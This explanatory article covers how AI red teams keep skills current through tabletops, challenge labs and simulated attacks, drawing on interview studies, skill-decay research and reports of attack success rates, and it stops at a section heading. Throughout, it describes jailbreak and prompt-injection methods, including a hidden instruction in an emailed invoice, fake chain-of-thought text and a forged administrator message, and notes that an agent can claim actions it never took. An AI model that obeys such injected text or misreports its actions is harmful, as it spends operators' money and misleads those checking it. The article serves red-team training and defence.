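# Tabletop exercises, challenge labs and simulated attacks for keeping AI red-team skills current

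## What are these exercises, and what must an AI red team keep current?

AI red teaming is the practice of testing an AI system by attacking it, with permission, to find failures before others do. The people who do it include hired experts, outsourced contractors, gig workers and unpaid volunteers (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025, *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*). They forget procedures they seldom carry out, and their knowledge goes out of date as developers change their models and defences, so an attack that works today may fail next month. Teams try to keep their skills current with exercises borrowed from emergency planning and computer security. In a tabletop exercise, they talk through an attack; in a challenge lab, they attack a practice target; and in a simulated attack, they attack a realistic system while defenders respond.

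### What a red-teamer does

Suppose a company gives its staff a chatbot that can look up staff records, read incoming email and approve purchases. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a type of AI that writes text in reply to text. It counts as an agent because it also takes actions with tools. The company asks a red-teamer to find out what an outsider or a dishonest employee could make it do.

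A red-teamer can try a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should refuse. They might ask for advice on tax fraud, be refused, and then ask again inside a short story or split the request across several harmless-looking messages.

Prompt injection is a different attack, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the model receives the developer's instructions and everyone else's words as one stream of text, with no reliable sign of which part to obey. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) traces the idea to SQL injection, an older attack in which words typed into a web form end up running as a database command. In the direct version, an employee types a chat message that poses as an order from the system's administrator and asks for a colleague's salary. In the indirect version, the attacker emails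 an invoice instead of using the chat. The invoice contains text that a human reader would not notice, instructing whatever model processes the mail to approve payment. When somebody in accounts asks the chatbot to summarise the morning's messages, it follows that instruction and pays the invoice.

A jailbreak mostly tests what the model will refuse, while prompt injection tests the whole system around it, including what the chatbot reads, what it may do, and whether a human confirms a payment. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that current practice concentrates on flaws in models and neglects the systems that contain them. The false invoice supports this argument, because paying invoices is the chatbot's job and even a model that is excellent at refusing harmful requests could still pay this one.

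The attack is only part of the work. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or work close to it, and identified four steps from their accounts: guessing at the risks, designing tests, carrying out the attacks and proposing fixes. For the chatbot, the steps are noticing that email can reach the payment tool, planting an invoice, checking whether money moved, and recommending that a person approve every new supplier.

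### The three formats

A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which a team works through an invented scenario without touching a live system. A facilitator might open by telling the team that a supplier has rung to ask why the company paid it twice. Twenty minutes later, the facilitator adds a new piece of information, called an inject, such as logs showing that the chatbot also opened a personnel file nobody had asked for. The participants then say what they would test next, whom they would tell, and who has the authority to switch off purchasing. The scenario stays fixed in the simplest version, but in more advanced ones, according to FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, a course page from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, scripted messages alter it and the players' decisions feed back into it. A consultant who runs tabletops for power companies told the trade journalist Billy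 Hurley that her injects range from a chief information officer stuck in a lift to a storm and a cyberattack on the same day.

A challenge lab is a deliberately vulnerable practice system with set tasks and automatic scoring. Here the trainer builds a copy of the chatbot, fills it with fake staff records and hides a secret string, the flag, in one of them. A player who gets the chatbot to reveal the flag pastes it into a scoring page to earn points. When players compete, the event is called a capture the flag (CTF). In "jeopardy" contests they solve separate puzzles. In "attack-defence" contests each team also defends its own system, which makes the format closer to a simulated attack. Unlike working testers, players solving a jeopardy puzzle know that a vulnerability exists.

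A simulated attack is an authorised exercise in which people or software attack a realistic system. The company might set up a cyber range, an isolated replica of its computer systems, with a working mailbox, a copy of the chatbot and a payment system that moves no real money. The red team sends its invoice, and the defenders, or blue team, watch the logs and try to notice the attack in time. If the two teams work together and share what they see during the exercise, it is called purple teaming.

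### Where the formats came from

The colours come from *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army took up in the early nineteenth century, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the RAND Corporation ran Cold War simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency set up red teams to assess the security of classified systems, and private "tiger teams" did similar work for hire in the 1990s.

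Tabletop exercises came to computing from emergency planning. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), Special Publication 800-84 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is an early and still useful guide that separates tabletop exercises from functional ones. A tabletop exercise consists only of discussion and involves no equipment. In a functional exercise, staff perform their duties in a simulated working environment, which makes it the closest precursor to the simulated attack. The guide recommends holding events periodically, and again after an organisation changes or rewrites its plans.

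Grance and colleagues had in mind responders who have a written plan for a power failure or a break-in and need to know their part in it. An AI red team's job is to attack, and it often has no such plan to rehearse. FEMA lists raising awareness, checking plans and rehearsing concepts as uses for tabletops. The only format it recommends for keeping up existing skills is the drill, a supervised run-through of a single function. It is therefore unclear whether tabletops maintain anything an attacker needs, despite their long record in emergency planning.

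Challenge labs grew out of capture-the-flag (CTF) contests. DEF CON, an American hacker conference, hosted the first widely recognised CTF in 1996, and universities, companies and armed forces later adopted the format for teaching and recruitment. AI red teaming came much later. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommended red teaming for AI but left open what skills a person needs to undermine an AI system, and how far they overlap with those needed to build one. In 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming event up to that point.

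### The skills, and which ones practitioners say they lack

Interview studies now partly answer the 2018 question. Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people who were attacking language models in the winter of 2022–23, most of them in their own time. Ren and colleagues' interviewees worked mainly in companies and universities, and more than half had under a year's experience. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of test attacks; fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry. The researchers all recorded what people said about their work but didn't test their ability, so the interviews are good evidence of what people find difficult and weaker evidence of how skilled they are.

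AI red-teaming requires at least six skills: knowing techniques, using tools, modelling threats, judging whether a result is a real failure, reporting it, and working as a team.

Inie and colleagues catalogued 35 techniques from their interviews, grouped under 12 strategies. Examples include encoding a request in an unusual format and inventing a character for the model to play. Testers may regularly use a narrower range. Of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, 19 concentrated on single exchanges, though some of the 22 pointed out that a conversation can draw out what one message cannot. A tester who concentrates on single exchanges would miss the employee who coaxes the chatbot towards an approval over six polite turns.

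*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes how teams now routinely use AI both to generate attacks and to decide whether they succeeded. Yet 11 of the 15 red-teamers whom Ren and colleagues asked had high hopes for automated tools but avoided relying on the available ones, which they called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs. The dataset builders had less choice about using them. One had helped run a competition that produced more than two million chats, far too many to read. Both groups need the skill of knowing when to trust a tool.

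Threat modelling means working out who would attack a system, what they want and how they could reach it. Red-teamers seem to be weak at this. When Ren and colleagues asked red-teamers whom they were protecting, the answers were vague and inconsistent. One described testing a government chatbot against a list of four to five thousand sensitive keywords. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues likewise found that interviewees often did not address the question of "risk for whom". A keyword test would miss the purchasing chatbot's failure, because the chatbot can approve a false invoice in polite language that contains none of the listed words.

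Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviewees had the most varied trouble with judging results. An attack might work once and then fail. A reply might open with a refusal but still supply the harmful material, or give bomb-making instructions that are made up and harmless. Interviewees could not decide whether reciting a pop song's lyrics counted as a copyright failure. Using another model as the judge did not solve the problem, because one interviewee found that an automated judge could score the same prompt differently on different occasions. When testing agents, the tester also has to check that reported actions happened. If a chatbot says it has approved a purchase, the tester has to look in the payment log, because a language model can write that sentence without having bought anything.

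Reporting falls short partly because red teamers don't habitually keep records and partly because the people they report to may not welcome findings. Most of Inie and colleagues' interviewees kept no orderly record of their prompts or the model's replies, though many said they should. Practice could fix that, but it would do less for the testers Ren and colleagues spoke to, who often began after developers had finished the product, when every finding meant delay. One recalled his boss hinting on the fifth day of testing that the red team should let the blue team win.

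Majumdar and colleagues want lawyers, ethicists and subject specialists involved in red teaming, and they cite evidence that most employee red-teamers have little grounding in law, language, history or culture. None of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed had worked with anyone outside computer science on red teaming. Bringing in outside experts isn't enough by itself, though. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees had brought in psychologists to help with a therapy chatbot, but their standard questionnaires, which work well enough in a clinic, confused and annoyed people when an AI sent them.

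Practitioners complain less about missing attack techniques than about problems with judgement, threat models, records and outside expertise. These complaints may understate the gaps in technique, because people can't report lacking a technique they have never heard of. The complaints do fit a wider pattern in research on responsible AI. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) counts more than 120 papers in which people responsible for the ethics of AI products lacked the expertise or training for the job, though that literature deals largely with the neighbouring field of fairness and privacy.

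### Forgetting a skill and outliving a technique

Skill decay is the loss of a trained skill during a period without use. Technique currency is how well the methods a tester knows match the systems and defences now in use. A team can keep its skills while losing technique currency, or the reverse.

Suppose two people test the chatbot. The first last examined an agent nine months ago. She remembers that a doctored invoice can trigger a payment, but she needs a day to work out how to trace which email caused it, and she forgets to save the logs. Her skill has decayed and she needs to practise, which she can do in an old challenge lab as long as the steps for tracing and recording have not changed. The second tester practises in that same lab every week and works quickly and tidily. But every phrasing he knows dates from before the developer last retrained the model, and none of them works any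 more. More practice in the lab will only make him better at using them. He needs a current model to attack and news of what other people have found.

Inie and colleagues called prompts "fragile" for this reason, and observed that techniques often go out of date sooner than strategies do. Ren and colleagues still listed prompt injection among the techniques for attacking generative AI in 2025, although one of Inie's interviewees had wondered whether it had worked only from early to late 2022. The interviewee had heard from another red-teamer that the classic form did not seem to work against a model from the AI company Anthropic. Particular wordings had stopped working, but models still could not reliably tell whose instructions to follow, which was the weakness those wordings exploited. A red team will therefore need to replace its wordings much more often than its strategies.

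A red team can also fail to stay current by dropping old attacks too soon. A manager told one of Ren and colleagues' interviewees to avoid strategies already documented online, assuming the engineers would have fixed them. If that assumption is wrong, the team stops testing for an attack that still works.

Some of the six skills are more likely to be forgotten, and others are more likely to go out of date. How to write a report that an engineer can reproduce changes little from year to year, so forgetting is the main danger. Knowledge of techniques and tools can be forgotten or become outdated. A threat model can go out of date overnight even if nobody has forgotten anything. For example, if last month's analysis covered only leaked staff records, it is out of date the day the company lets its chatbot approve purchases. The rate of loss is harder to estimate because most measurements of skill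 decay come from medicine and other fields.

### Confidence and competence

Team confidence is the members' shared belief that they can do the job together. Competence is how well they do it when tested. Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they succeed, and red teaming gives people few chances to improve it. If a team attacks the chatbot for a week and gets nowhere, the result doesn't show whether the chatbot is secure or the team is weak. A challenge lab avoids this problem because its builder planted a vulnerability for the team to find. A tabletop has no such check unless the organisers decide beforehand what would count as doing well. Brian Donohue, a security researcher whom Hurley interviewed, said that people who skip that step end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons". They may leave with a useful sense of who does what, but also with more confidence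 that they would catch the false invoice, even though none of them has tried.

Confidence is some guide to success. Inie and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which 92 people from varied backgrounds tried to jailbreak language models, and those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to succeed more often. But people without special training also succeeded, and the study covered individuals attacking chat models, so it is weak evidence of how well a team can judge its own chances against an agent with access to payments.

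## How quickly do AI red-team skills go out of date?

People who stop using a hands-on skill lose half of the accuracy they gained from training in about six and a half months. This figure comes from fields such as medicine, sport and the military, and it may not hold for AI red-teamers. An attack on AI models can lose most of its effectiveness less than a year after the developer learns about it, but the evidence for this comes mostly from one company's tests of its own products.

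### Forgetting

Tatel and Ackerman (2025), in *Procedural skill retention and decay*, combined 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports. Each effect size is the difference between people's performance at the end of training and their performance after a period without using the skill. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for every month of disuse. Speed and scores that combined speed with accuracy each fell by 0.06 standard deviations per month.

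A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. Using it as the unit lets researchers compare a study that counts errors with one that marks people out of 100. Suppose newly trained testers average 70 points on a practical exam, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A loss of 0.08 standard deviations a month is then 0.8 points a month, which adds up to 2.4 points (0.24 standard deviations) after three months and 9.6 points (0.96 standard deviations) after twelve. If the scores follow a bell curve, an average tester would still beat about 41 in every 100 newly trained testers after three months away, and about 17 after a year.

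Tatel and Ackerman also calculated that people lose half of what they gained from training in about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for mixed scores. Accuracy reaches the halfway point in half the time speed does, though its monthly rate of loss is only a third higher. This is probably because training improved speed more, so there was more to lose.

The calculation assumes that people forget at a steady rate, but nobody can lose more than they learned. In *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, an earlier version of the analysis, Tatel (2023) estimated that the gains from training disappeared entirely between 1 and 2.5 years after people acquired them. It would be unwise to extend the calculation much past a year.

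A moderate average loss can still put many people below a pass mark. Tatel cites a study in which only 5% of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after first qualifying. The averages also hide variation between tasks. Tatel and Ackerman say that how quickly people lose a skill may depend on the type of task, its complexity, the instructions they received and any occasional chance to use the skill.

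### Do AI red-teamers forget at the same rate?

AI red-teamers probably don't forget at the rate Tatel found for procedural skills, though it is hard to say whether they forget faster or slower. Tatel counts a skill as procedural only if it involves a physical action other than speaking, such as inserting a breathing tube or steering a drone. Reciting the steps or picking the right answer in a multiple-choice test does not count. Red-teamers do type, but the difficult part of tricking a chatbot is deciding what to try next and recognising whether it worked.

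An older review, *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), covers tasks of that kind, using 189 data points from 53 articles. People had lost almost nothing immediately after training and 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year. The second figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.96 above, because some of those people had gone much longer than twelve months without practice. People lost more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that tested accuracy than on those that tested speed. Both results suggest that a red-teamer would forget faster than Tatel and Ackerman's averages imply.

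Other results in the same review suggest the opposite. People retained real-world tasks better than artificial ones. Arthur and colleagues had expected this because real tasks are more complex, so people process them more thoroughly, and because people care more about staying good at them. The review also describes earlier experiments in which people retained open-ended tasks, such as problem solving, better than fixed sequences, such as a pilot's preflight check. If the same is true of red teaming, we would expect to see testers like the one who came back after nine months and remembered the doctored invoice but forgot to save the logs.

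Arthur and colleagues counted mental rehearsal as practice, so they left out any study in which people rehearsed that way during the gap. They cite evidence that mental practice helps more with cognitive tasks than with physical ones. A red-teamer who spends a few months without red-teaming, but reads about other people's attacks and imagines how they would work on the chatbot, may therefore forget less than their figures suggest. Also, 88% of the data points came from laboratory studies, where conditions differ greatly from those in a working security team.

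Neither review gives a rate of decay for AI red-team skills, and neither do the interview studies of red teamers. The 6.5-month figure is a reasonable first guess for a team without a better estimate, but a team could also measure its own skill loss by timing testers and counting their mistakes on a planted vulnerability before a break and on a similar one afterwards. Tatel and Ackerman warn that people relearn as soon as they start again, so the first attempt after the break is the best measure of what they retained. They also warn that people who rush may make more mistakes without having forgotten anything, so the team needs to record both time and errors. The model under attack also has to stay the same, or the results will reflect changes in the model as well as in the testers.

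### How fast attacks stop working

Targets change, and developers train new models to resist known attacks. A well-documented example is the "fake chain of thought" attack. A chain of thought is the notes a model writes as it works through a problem. The attacker writes text that imitates those notes and puts it where the model will read it, such as in a search result. The model then treats the text as its own earlier reasoning and acts on it.

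OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that an attack discovered by an early version of GPT-Red, the company's automated attacker, worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and now works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in the GPT-5.6 family. The technical paper on the same system, also titled *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), reports that resistance rose from 5.2% to 95.9%, so success fell from 94.8% to 4.1%.

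The attack went from near-certain success against GPT-5.1 to frequent failure against GPT-5.6 in less than a year. GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025. It followed GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, and was the target in a prompt-injection contest in the last quarter of the year. OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026. The attack was also known outside OpenAI for at least part of that time. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* describes a separate team that devised a very similar attack at around the same time, as part of a winning entry in a hackathon that OpenAI launched in August 2025.

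Other prompt injections have become less effective at different speeds. The table adds two sets of known attacks from the safety report just mentioned, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). It also adds a result that OpenAI gave to MIT Technology Review for GPT-Red's strongest attacks.

| Type of attack | Success on an older model | Success on GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fake chain of thought | Over 95% (GPT-5.1) | Under 10% |
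| Known injections through connected apps | 35% (GPT-5.1) | About 0% |
| Stronger injections through search results and software tools | 58% (GPT-5.1) | 9% |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks | Over 90% (GPT-5) | Under 23% |

Prompt injections go out of date at different rates, even against one company's models. The success rate of the injections through connected apps, such as email and calendars, had already fallen to 3% on GPT-5.2. The success rate of the stronger injections through search results and tools fell more gradually, to 43% on GPT-5.2, 30% on GPT-5.4 and 9% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

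These figures probably exaggerate how fast attacks age in general. OpenAI already had every attack in the table and had been training its models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. An attack that nobody has reported to the developer could last much longer. Old models also stay as weak as they were, so a fake chain of thought is still a risk for a company whose chatbot runs on GPT-5.1. An attack that succeeds 4% of the time is a poor use of a tester's time, but it may still be worthwhile for a criminal who can automate thousands of attempts.

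Jailbreaks have gone out of date at a less regular pace. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol, without its outer layers of protection, against elaborate multi-message jailbreaks, and it resisted them about as well as GPT-5.5 had. The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra was larger on a separate set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, where OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also retested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, which makes it harder to miss an old attack that has started working again.

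### How long experts need to find a new attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to break the older system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to break the newer one.

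The work the expert had to do is more revealing than the ratio. The expert only had to find and apply a publicly known weakness to break the older system, but had to develop a new jailbreak for the newer one. A tester who had memorised every published attack but couldn't invent one might have broken the older system in minutes and never broken the newer one.

The 40-fold figure covers only requests for help with biological misuse, which AISI describes as one of the most heavily defended areas. It also compares just two systems, which may have come from different developers. Other areas have seen much less progress. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gave AISI's times as five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. AISI also found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The effort that developers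 put into their defences mattered more. A red team therefore can't assume that its attacks are out of date just because the target model is new and more capable.

The GPT-5.6 system card says that in more recent tests AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round, often within hours. AISI's testers could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and the live verdicts of OpenAI's filters. A real attacker would have none of that, so these times aren't comparable with the seven hours for biological misuse. OpenAI worked to block the particular jailbreaks that AISI reported, and AISI expects further testing to turn up similar ones.

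A test from the same month shows how much the target affects whether an attack is out of date. The research nonprofit FAR.AI gathered more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and combined them into 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The manager who told a red-teamer to avoid documented attacks would have been right about GPT-5.6 Sol, but the same advice would have led the red-teamer to miss hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5.

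### What ages fast and what ages slowly

FAR.AI's documented techniques failed on GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI's experts kept finding new attacks that worked on models from the same family. The comparison is rough, because AISI had privileged access and did at least some of its testing before OpenAI had finished its fixes. Still, it suggests that the ability to work out new attacks stays useful for longer than any particular list of attacks.

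That would fit what Inie and colleagues heard from practitioners, who saw techniques go out of date sooner than strategies. The fake chain of thought, for example, is a recent technique that has already lost most of its effect on OpenAI's newer models. The strategy behind it, passing off an outsider's words as something the model trusts, is as old as prompt injection and still works in other forms. Wallace and colleagues report that in 2026 a message with forged details that marked it as coming from a trusted administrator persuaded an AI agent running a vending machine to cut its prices.

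The exact wording of an attack probably goes out of date fastest, since it may fail as soon as the developer updates the model. Techniques probably last longer, and knowledge of how a system's defences fit together probably ages at a similar pace to techniques, because developers add new layers. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, has filters that monitor the model's internal activity and can pause an answer halfway through while a separate check determines whether to block it. A tester who learned on models that simply refused could mistake a blocked answer for the model's own refusal and waste a day rewording the request.

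Strategies should last longer, and the method of forming a guess about a system and testing it probably ages slowest, because it doesn't depend on which model the system uses. Suppose a tester suspects that the purchasing chatbot is more likely to act on an email when it looks like part of an existing conversation with a supplier. She sends the same test invoice several times as a new email and several times as a reply in an old thread, changing nothing else, and checks the payment log to see which invoices the chatbot paid. If it paid only those sent as replies, she has learned something about the system that she can use with any wording. If it paid none, she changes one other thing and tries again.

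The ordering is an inference, because none of these studies followed the same testers across model generations to see which parts of their knowledge remained useful. The closest support is OpenAI's statement that outside red-teamers who return for successive launches build on their knowledge instead of starting from scratch, but that is a customer's impression, not a measurement. FAR.AI's results do show that skill in using old material matters. On Grok 4.5, 1,000 randomly assembled attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks, while 500 assembled with expert guidance produced 385. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's own account of the test, every weakness belonged to a known class of attack, so the experts' advantage lay in choosing and combining techniques that anyone could have looked up.

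Testers can quickly forget a skill even if it goes out of date slowly. Forming and testing a guess is a cognitive skill, and Arthur and colleagues found greater losses after disuse for skills of this kind. After a year off, a tester may find that her list of wordings no longer works, and that she has forgotten how to carefully carry out a method that would still be effective.

### Why an old lab keeps some skills and not others

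Suppose the tester who practises in the same lab every week is attacking GPT-5.1, and his team hasn't updated the lab since building it in late 2025. He succeeds with the fake chain of thought about 19 times in 20. On GPT-5.6 Sol he would succeed fewer than two times in 20, but he couldn't tell that from his lab scores.

His weekly practice should still maintain the habits of setting up an attack, reading the logs, confirming that the attack worked and writing down what he did. Arthur and colleagues cite several earlier reviews in which overlearning, or continuing to practise a task after mastering it, appears to be the most important protection against forgetting. Unfortunately, he is overlearning the attack as well as these habits.

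The lab will also make his memory look better than it is. Arthur and colleagues found that people seemed to lose less skill when they were tested in conditions similar to those they had learned in. An unchanged lab has the same screens, mailbox and model every time, which help him remember what to do. A client's system will have few of those cues.

Wallace and colleagues saw a comparable effect in software. When they trained an AI attacker against opponents that did not learn, it improved mainly against the opponent it had practised on. It did worse against unfamiliar ones and was more likely to settle into a narrow range of attacks. This is only an analogy, because people do not learn the way AI models do, but a tester who meets the same target every week has just as little reason to try anything new.

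The tester may also misjudge his own skill. Months of succeeding 19 times in 20 give him good reason to be confident in the lab but little reason elsewhere, so he may take a failed attack on a client's chatbot as proof that it is secure.

A team can tell whether a tester has forgotten skills or his techniques have gone out of date by keeping the old lab and adding tasks of similar design built around a current model. If his score in the old lab has dropped, he has forgotten something, because the lab has not changed. If he does as well as ever there but fails the new tasks, his techniques are probably out of date.

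## What does a tabletop exercise teach people who attack AI systems?

A tabletop exercise can teach red-teamers to decide what to attack, which tests to run and what to report, but it can't show them whether an attack works, because nobody carries one out. Most AI tabletops train the people who respond to attacks, so a red team has to change the scenario, the injects and the decisions players are asked to make if it wants to practise its own job.

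### How to run an exercise

An organiser starts with an objective, which is what the players should be able to do by the end. In *From Paper to Platform* (2024), Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues describe a tabletop exercise they ran over three years for 91 computing students in the Czech Republic. Its objectives were for the students to assess a cyber incident, coordinate the response and limit the damage to a large organisation.

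The organiser then writes a scenario that makes the players do those things. The students' scenario came from a real attack on their university. A fake email had tricked several employees into entering their passwords on a fraudulent website, and the attacker then read sensitive information and deleted files. In groups of three or four, the students played the university's incident response team. A company might add a lawyer or a press officer, because the players may have to decide whom to notify.

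Injects move the exercise forward. The students kept receiving emails from affected employees, and some arrived only if a group had taken a particular action or failed to take it in time. The groups had to discuss each message, agree on a response without a list of options to choose from, and carry it out with simplified imitations of tools such as email and a web browser. If a group got stuck, an instructor asked a guiding question or included a hint in a reply.

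Colleagues and older students tested the whole exercise before each session to catch mistakes. The session took 80 to 90 minutes. Tabletops normally end with a debrief, where most of the explicit learning happens, according to *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024), a survey of published exercises. The players review their decisions and learn about parts of the scenario they never saw.

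The organiser should then turn each gap into an action with an owner and a date. A vague action such as "Improve contact with the payments team" will probably lead to nothing. If the security manager agrees to add the team's out-of-hours number to the plan by Friday, somebody can check that day whether it is there.

### Two government exercises on AI incidents

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents in June 2024. More than 50 AI experts spent four hours at a Microsoft building in Virginia working through a fictional AI incident. They came from companies including OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, and from agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency. A second exercise added organisations that use AI in critical infrastructure.

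CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* sets out what both exercises were meant to explore. The four main objectives come down to these questions:

- What information should companies and governments share about an incident involving AI?
- How do companies respond when such an incident unfolds in several stages?
- What is missing from their current response plans?
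- What do companies, the US government and international partners need from one another?

Participants in the second exercise also tried out a draft of CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook. The playbook guides companies on how to voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and explains what CISA may do with that information. CISA says about 150 specialists shaped the playbook through the two exercises.

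A red-teamer could learn something useful from the exercise about reporting, such as whom to tell about a vulnerability that affects several companies. The head of HiddenLayer, an AI security company that took part, called simulated threats to AI "an invaluable training ground" for security teams. But participants start with an incident and practise responding to it, and none of the stated objectives involves finding a vulnerability or planning an attack.

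### Card games as a cheap alternative

A team that can't spare four hours or write its own scenario can play a card game such as HAIWIRE. It comes from IQT Labs, part of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. The players draw a card describing an AI incident, discuss it for about two minutes, and then face two to four injects, depending on how serious the incident is. They roll a ten-sided die to see whether each response worked. In a group of five or more, one player can act as the "Conscience of the Community", who reflects on how well the group dealt with the harm. Each incident takes 12 to 15 minutes.

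Under the rules from IQT Labs, a response fails on any roll from 1 to 7, so an excellent plan fails as often as a terrible one. This may teach people to have another plan ready, but they can't judge the first plan by its result.

The sample cards from IQT Labs include a ride-hailing company that charges more for trips to areas with more ethnic minority residents, and a lender whose algorithm offers men ten times as much credit as women. Neither case involves an attacker. Brennen (2026) reports in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* that 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 involved no attacker, which helps explain the choice of examples. Those incidents predate ChatGPT, so the proportion may have changed. The game could still help red-teamers who struggle to say whom they are protecting, because every card describes someone being harmed.

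Backdoors & Breaches is closer to computer security. One player, the Incident Captain, secretly chooses four attack cards, which cover how the attacker got in, gained further access, kept it, and controlled the machines or took data out. The other players, ideally five to seven, choose how to investigate and roll a 20-sided die to see whether they uncover a card. Under the rules in Black Hills Information Security's *The Original Incident Response Card Game*, the players win if they reveal all four cards within ten turns.

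An open-source expansion gives the game AI scenarios. *Learn practical skills TODAY to prepare for AI Incident Response* (Soward, 2025) lists four types: a compromise of research and development, a major breach through an AI system, defacement or manipulation of an AI system, and exploitation of one. Play takes 30 to 60 minutes, and a debrief and survey take about 20 more. Again, the players are incident responders or the commander who directs them.

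The monitoring company Datadog has published a scenario in which an AI web application is vulnerable to prompt injection. The players notice strange behaviour in the surrounding systems and shut down part of the application, but the suspicious activity resumes. They practise tracing how the attacker kept access. A red-teamer would also want to practise finding the vulnerability before anyone exploited it.

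Two variations bring the game closer to an attacker's work. In the "open face" version described in Datadog's *Backdoors & Breaches* (2026), a facilitator turned the attack cards face up and asked why a particular detection method would work. A red team could ask which detection methods each attack would evade. In the competitive version, from Black Hills Information Security's *Introducing the Original Tabletop Incident Response Card Game*, players build chains of attacks against one another. They practise combining known steps rather than inventing attacks, since the cards supply them. This has some value because the experts who helped FAR.AI break Grok 4.5 also worked by choosing and combining known techniques.

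### What must change for attackers

An exercise for responders usually starts after something has gone wrong. The AI Action Summit in Paris held one on 11 February 2025. In its scenario, criminals used prompt injection against an AI office assistant to steal data from a fictional financial company. A state-backed attacker had also poisoned the training data of a video surveillance model, causing false alarms that led a fictional airport to evacuate. The organisers had worked out both attacks before the players arrived. The facilitator's brief, AI Action Summit's *AI & Cyber* (2025), describes them step by step and carries the warning "Do not distribute to the players".

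Red-teamers should work out for themselves how somebody could misuse a working system, given an incomplete description of it. An older format from the cybersecurity teacher Rain Ottis gives students this kind of practice by having red teams write an attack scenario that blue teams must handle. Švábenský and colleagues say that Ottis reported on eight such exercises with 250 students in all. The students played both sides and used the feedback session to uncover the other side's goals and motives.

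Injects for responders usually bring more bad news about the incident, but injects for attackers should alter the target or cast doubt on the evidence, because those surprises make their plans outdated. They then have to decide which test to drop, when to stop, and whether a doubtful result belongs in the report.

A tabletop is also a good place to practise planning, which research on AI red teaming tends to leave out. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) drew on an earlier review to compare 99 papers on AI red teams with 69 on conventional cyber red teams. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, in which the testers and the system's owner agree on goals, limits and rules before anyone attacks. None reported scanning the system or analysing its vulnerabilities. The cyber papers covered these stages better, though none described an attack on an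 AI component. Some AI researchers may have planned carefully without reporting it, so the comparison probably exaggerates the gap in practice.

Sinha and colleagues want AI red teams to borrow conventional red teams' rules of engagement, threat models and reporting procedures. They acknowledge the opposing view that AI differs so much from other software that a structure borrowed from cybersecurity would hold the field back. They reply that attackers take the easiest route, whether through the model or the software around it. This argument is convincing for the purchasing chatbot. It is less convincing for a team testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice to a distressed teenager, because that team needs a psychologist's expertise more than a network diagram. Sinha and colleagues themselves recommend consulting such experts.

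Red-teamers would also need to practise writing a different sort of report. A programmer can often fix an ordinary software vulnerability with a small code change, but many weaknesses in AI models have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the general class of weakness separately from each instance, and adding layers of protection around the model. For the false invoice, blocking the specific wording would be a poor recommendation because the next attacker will use different wording.

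### Carnegie Mellon's wargame

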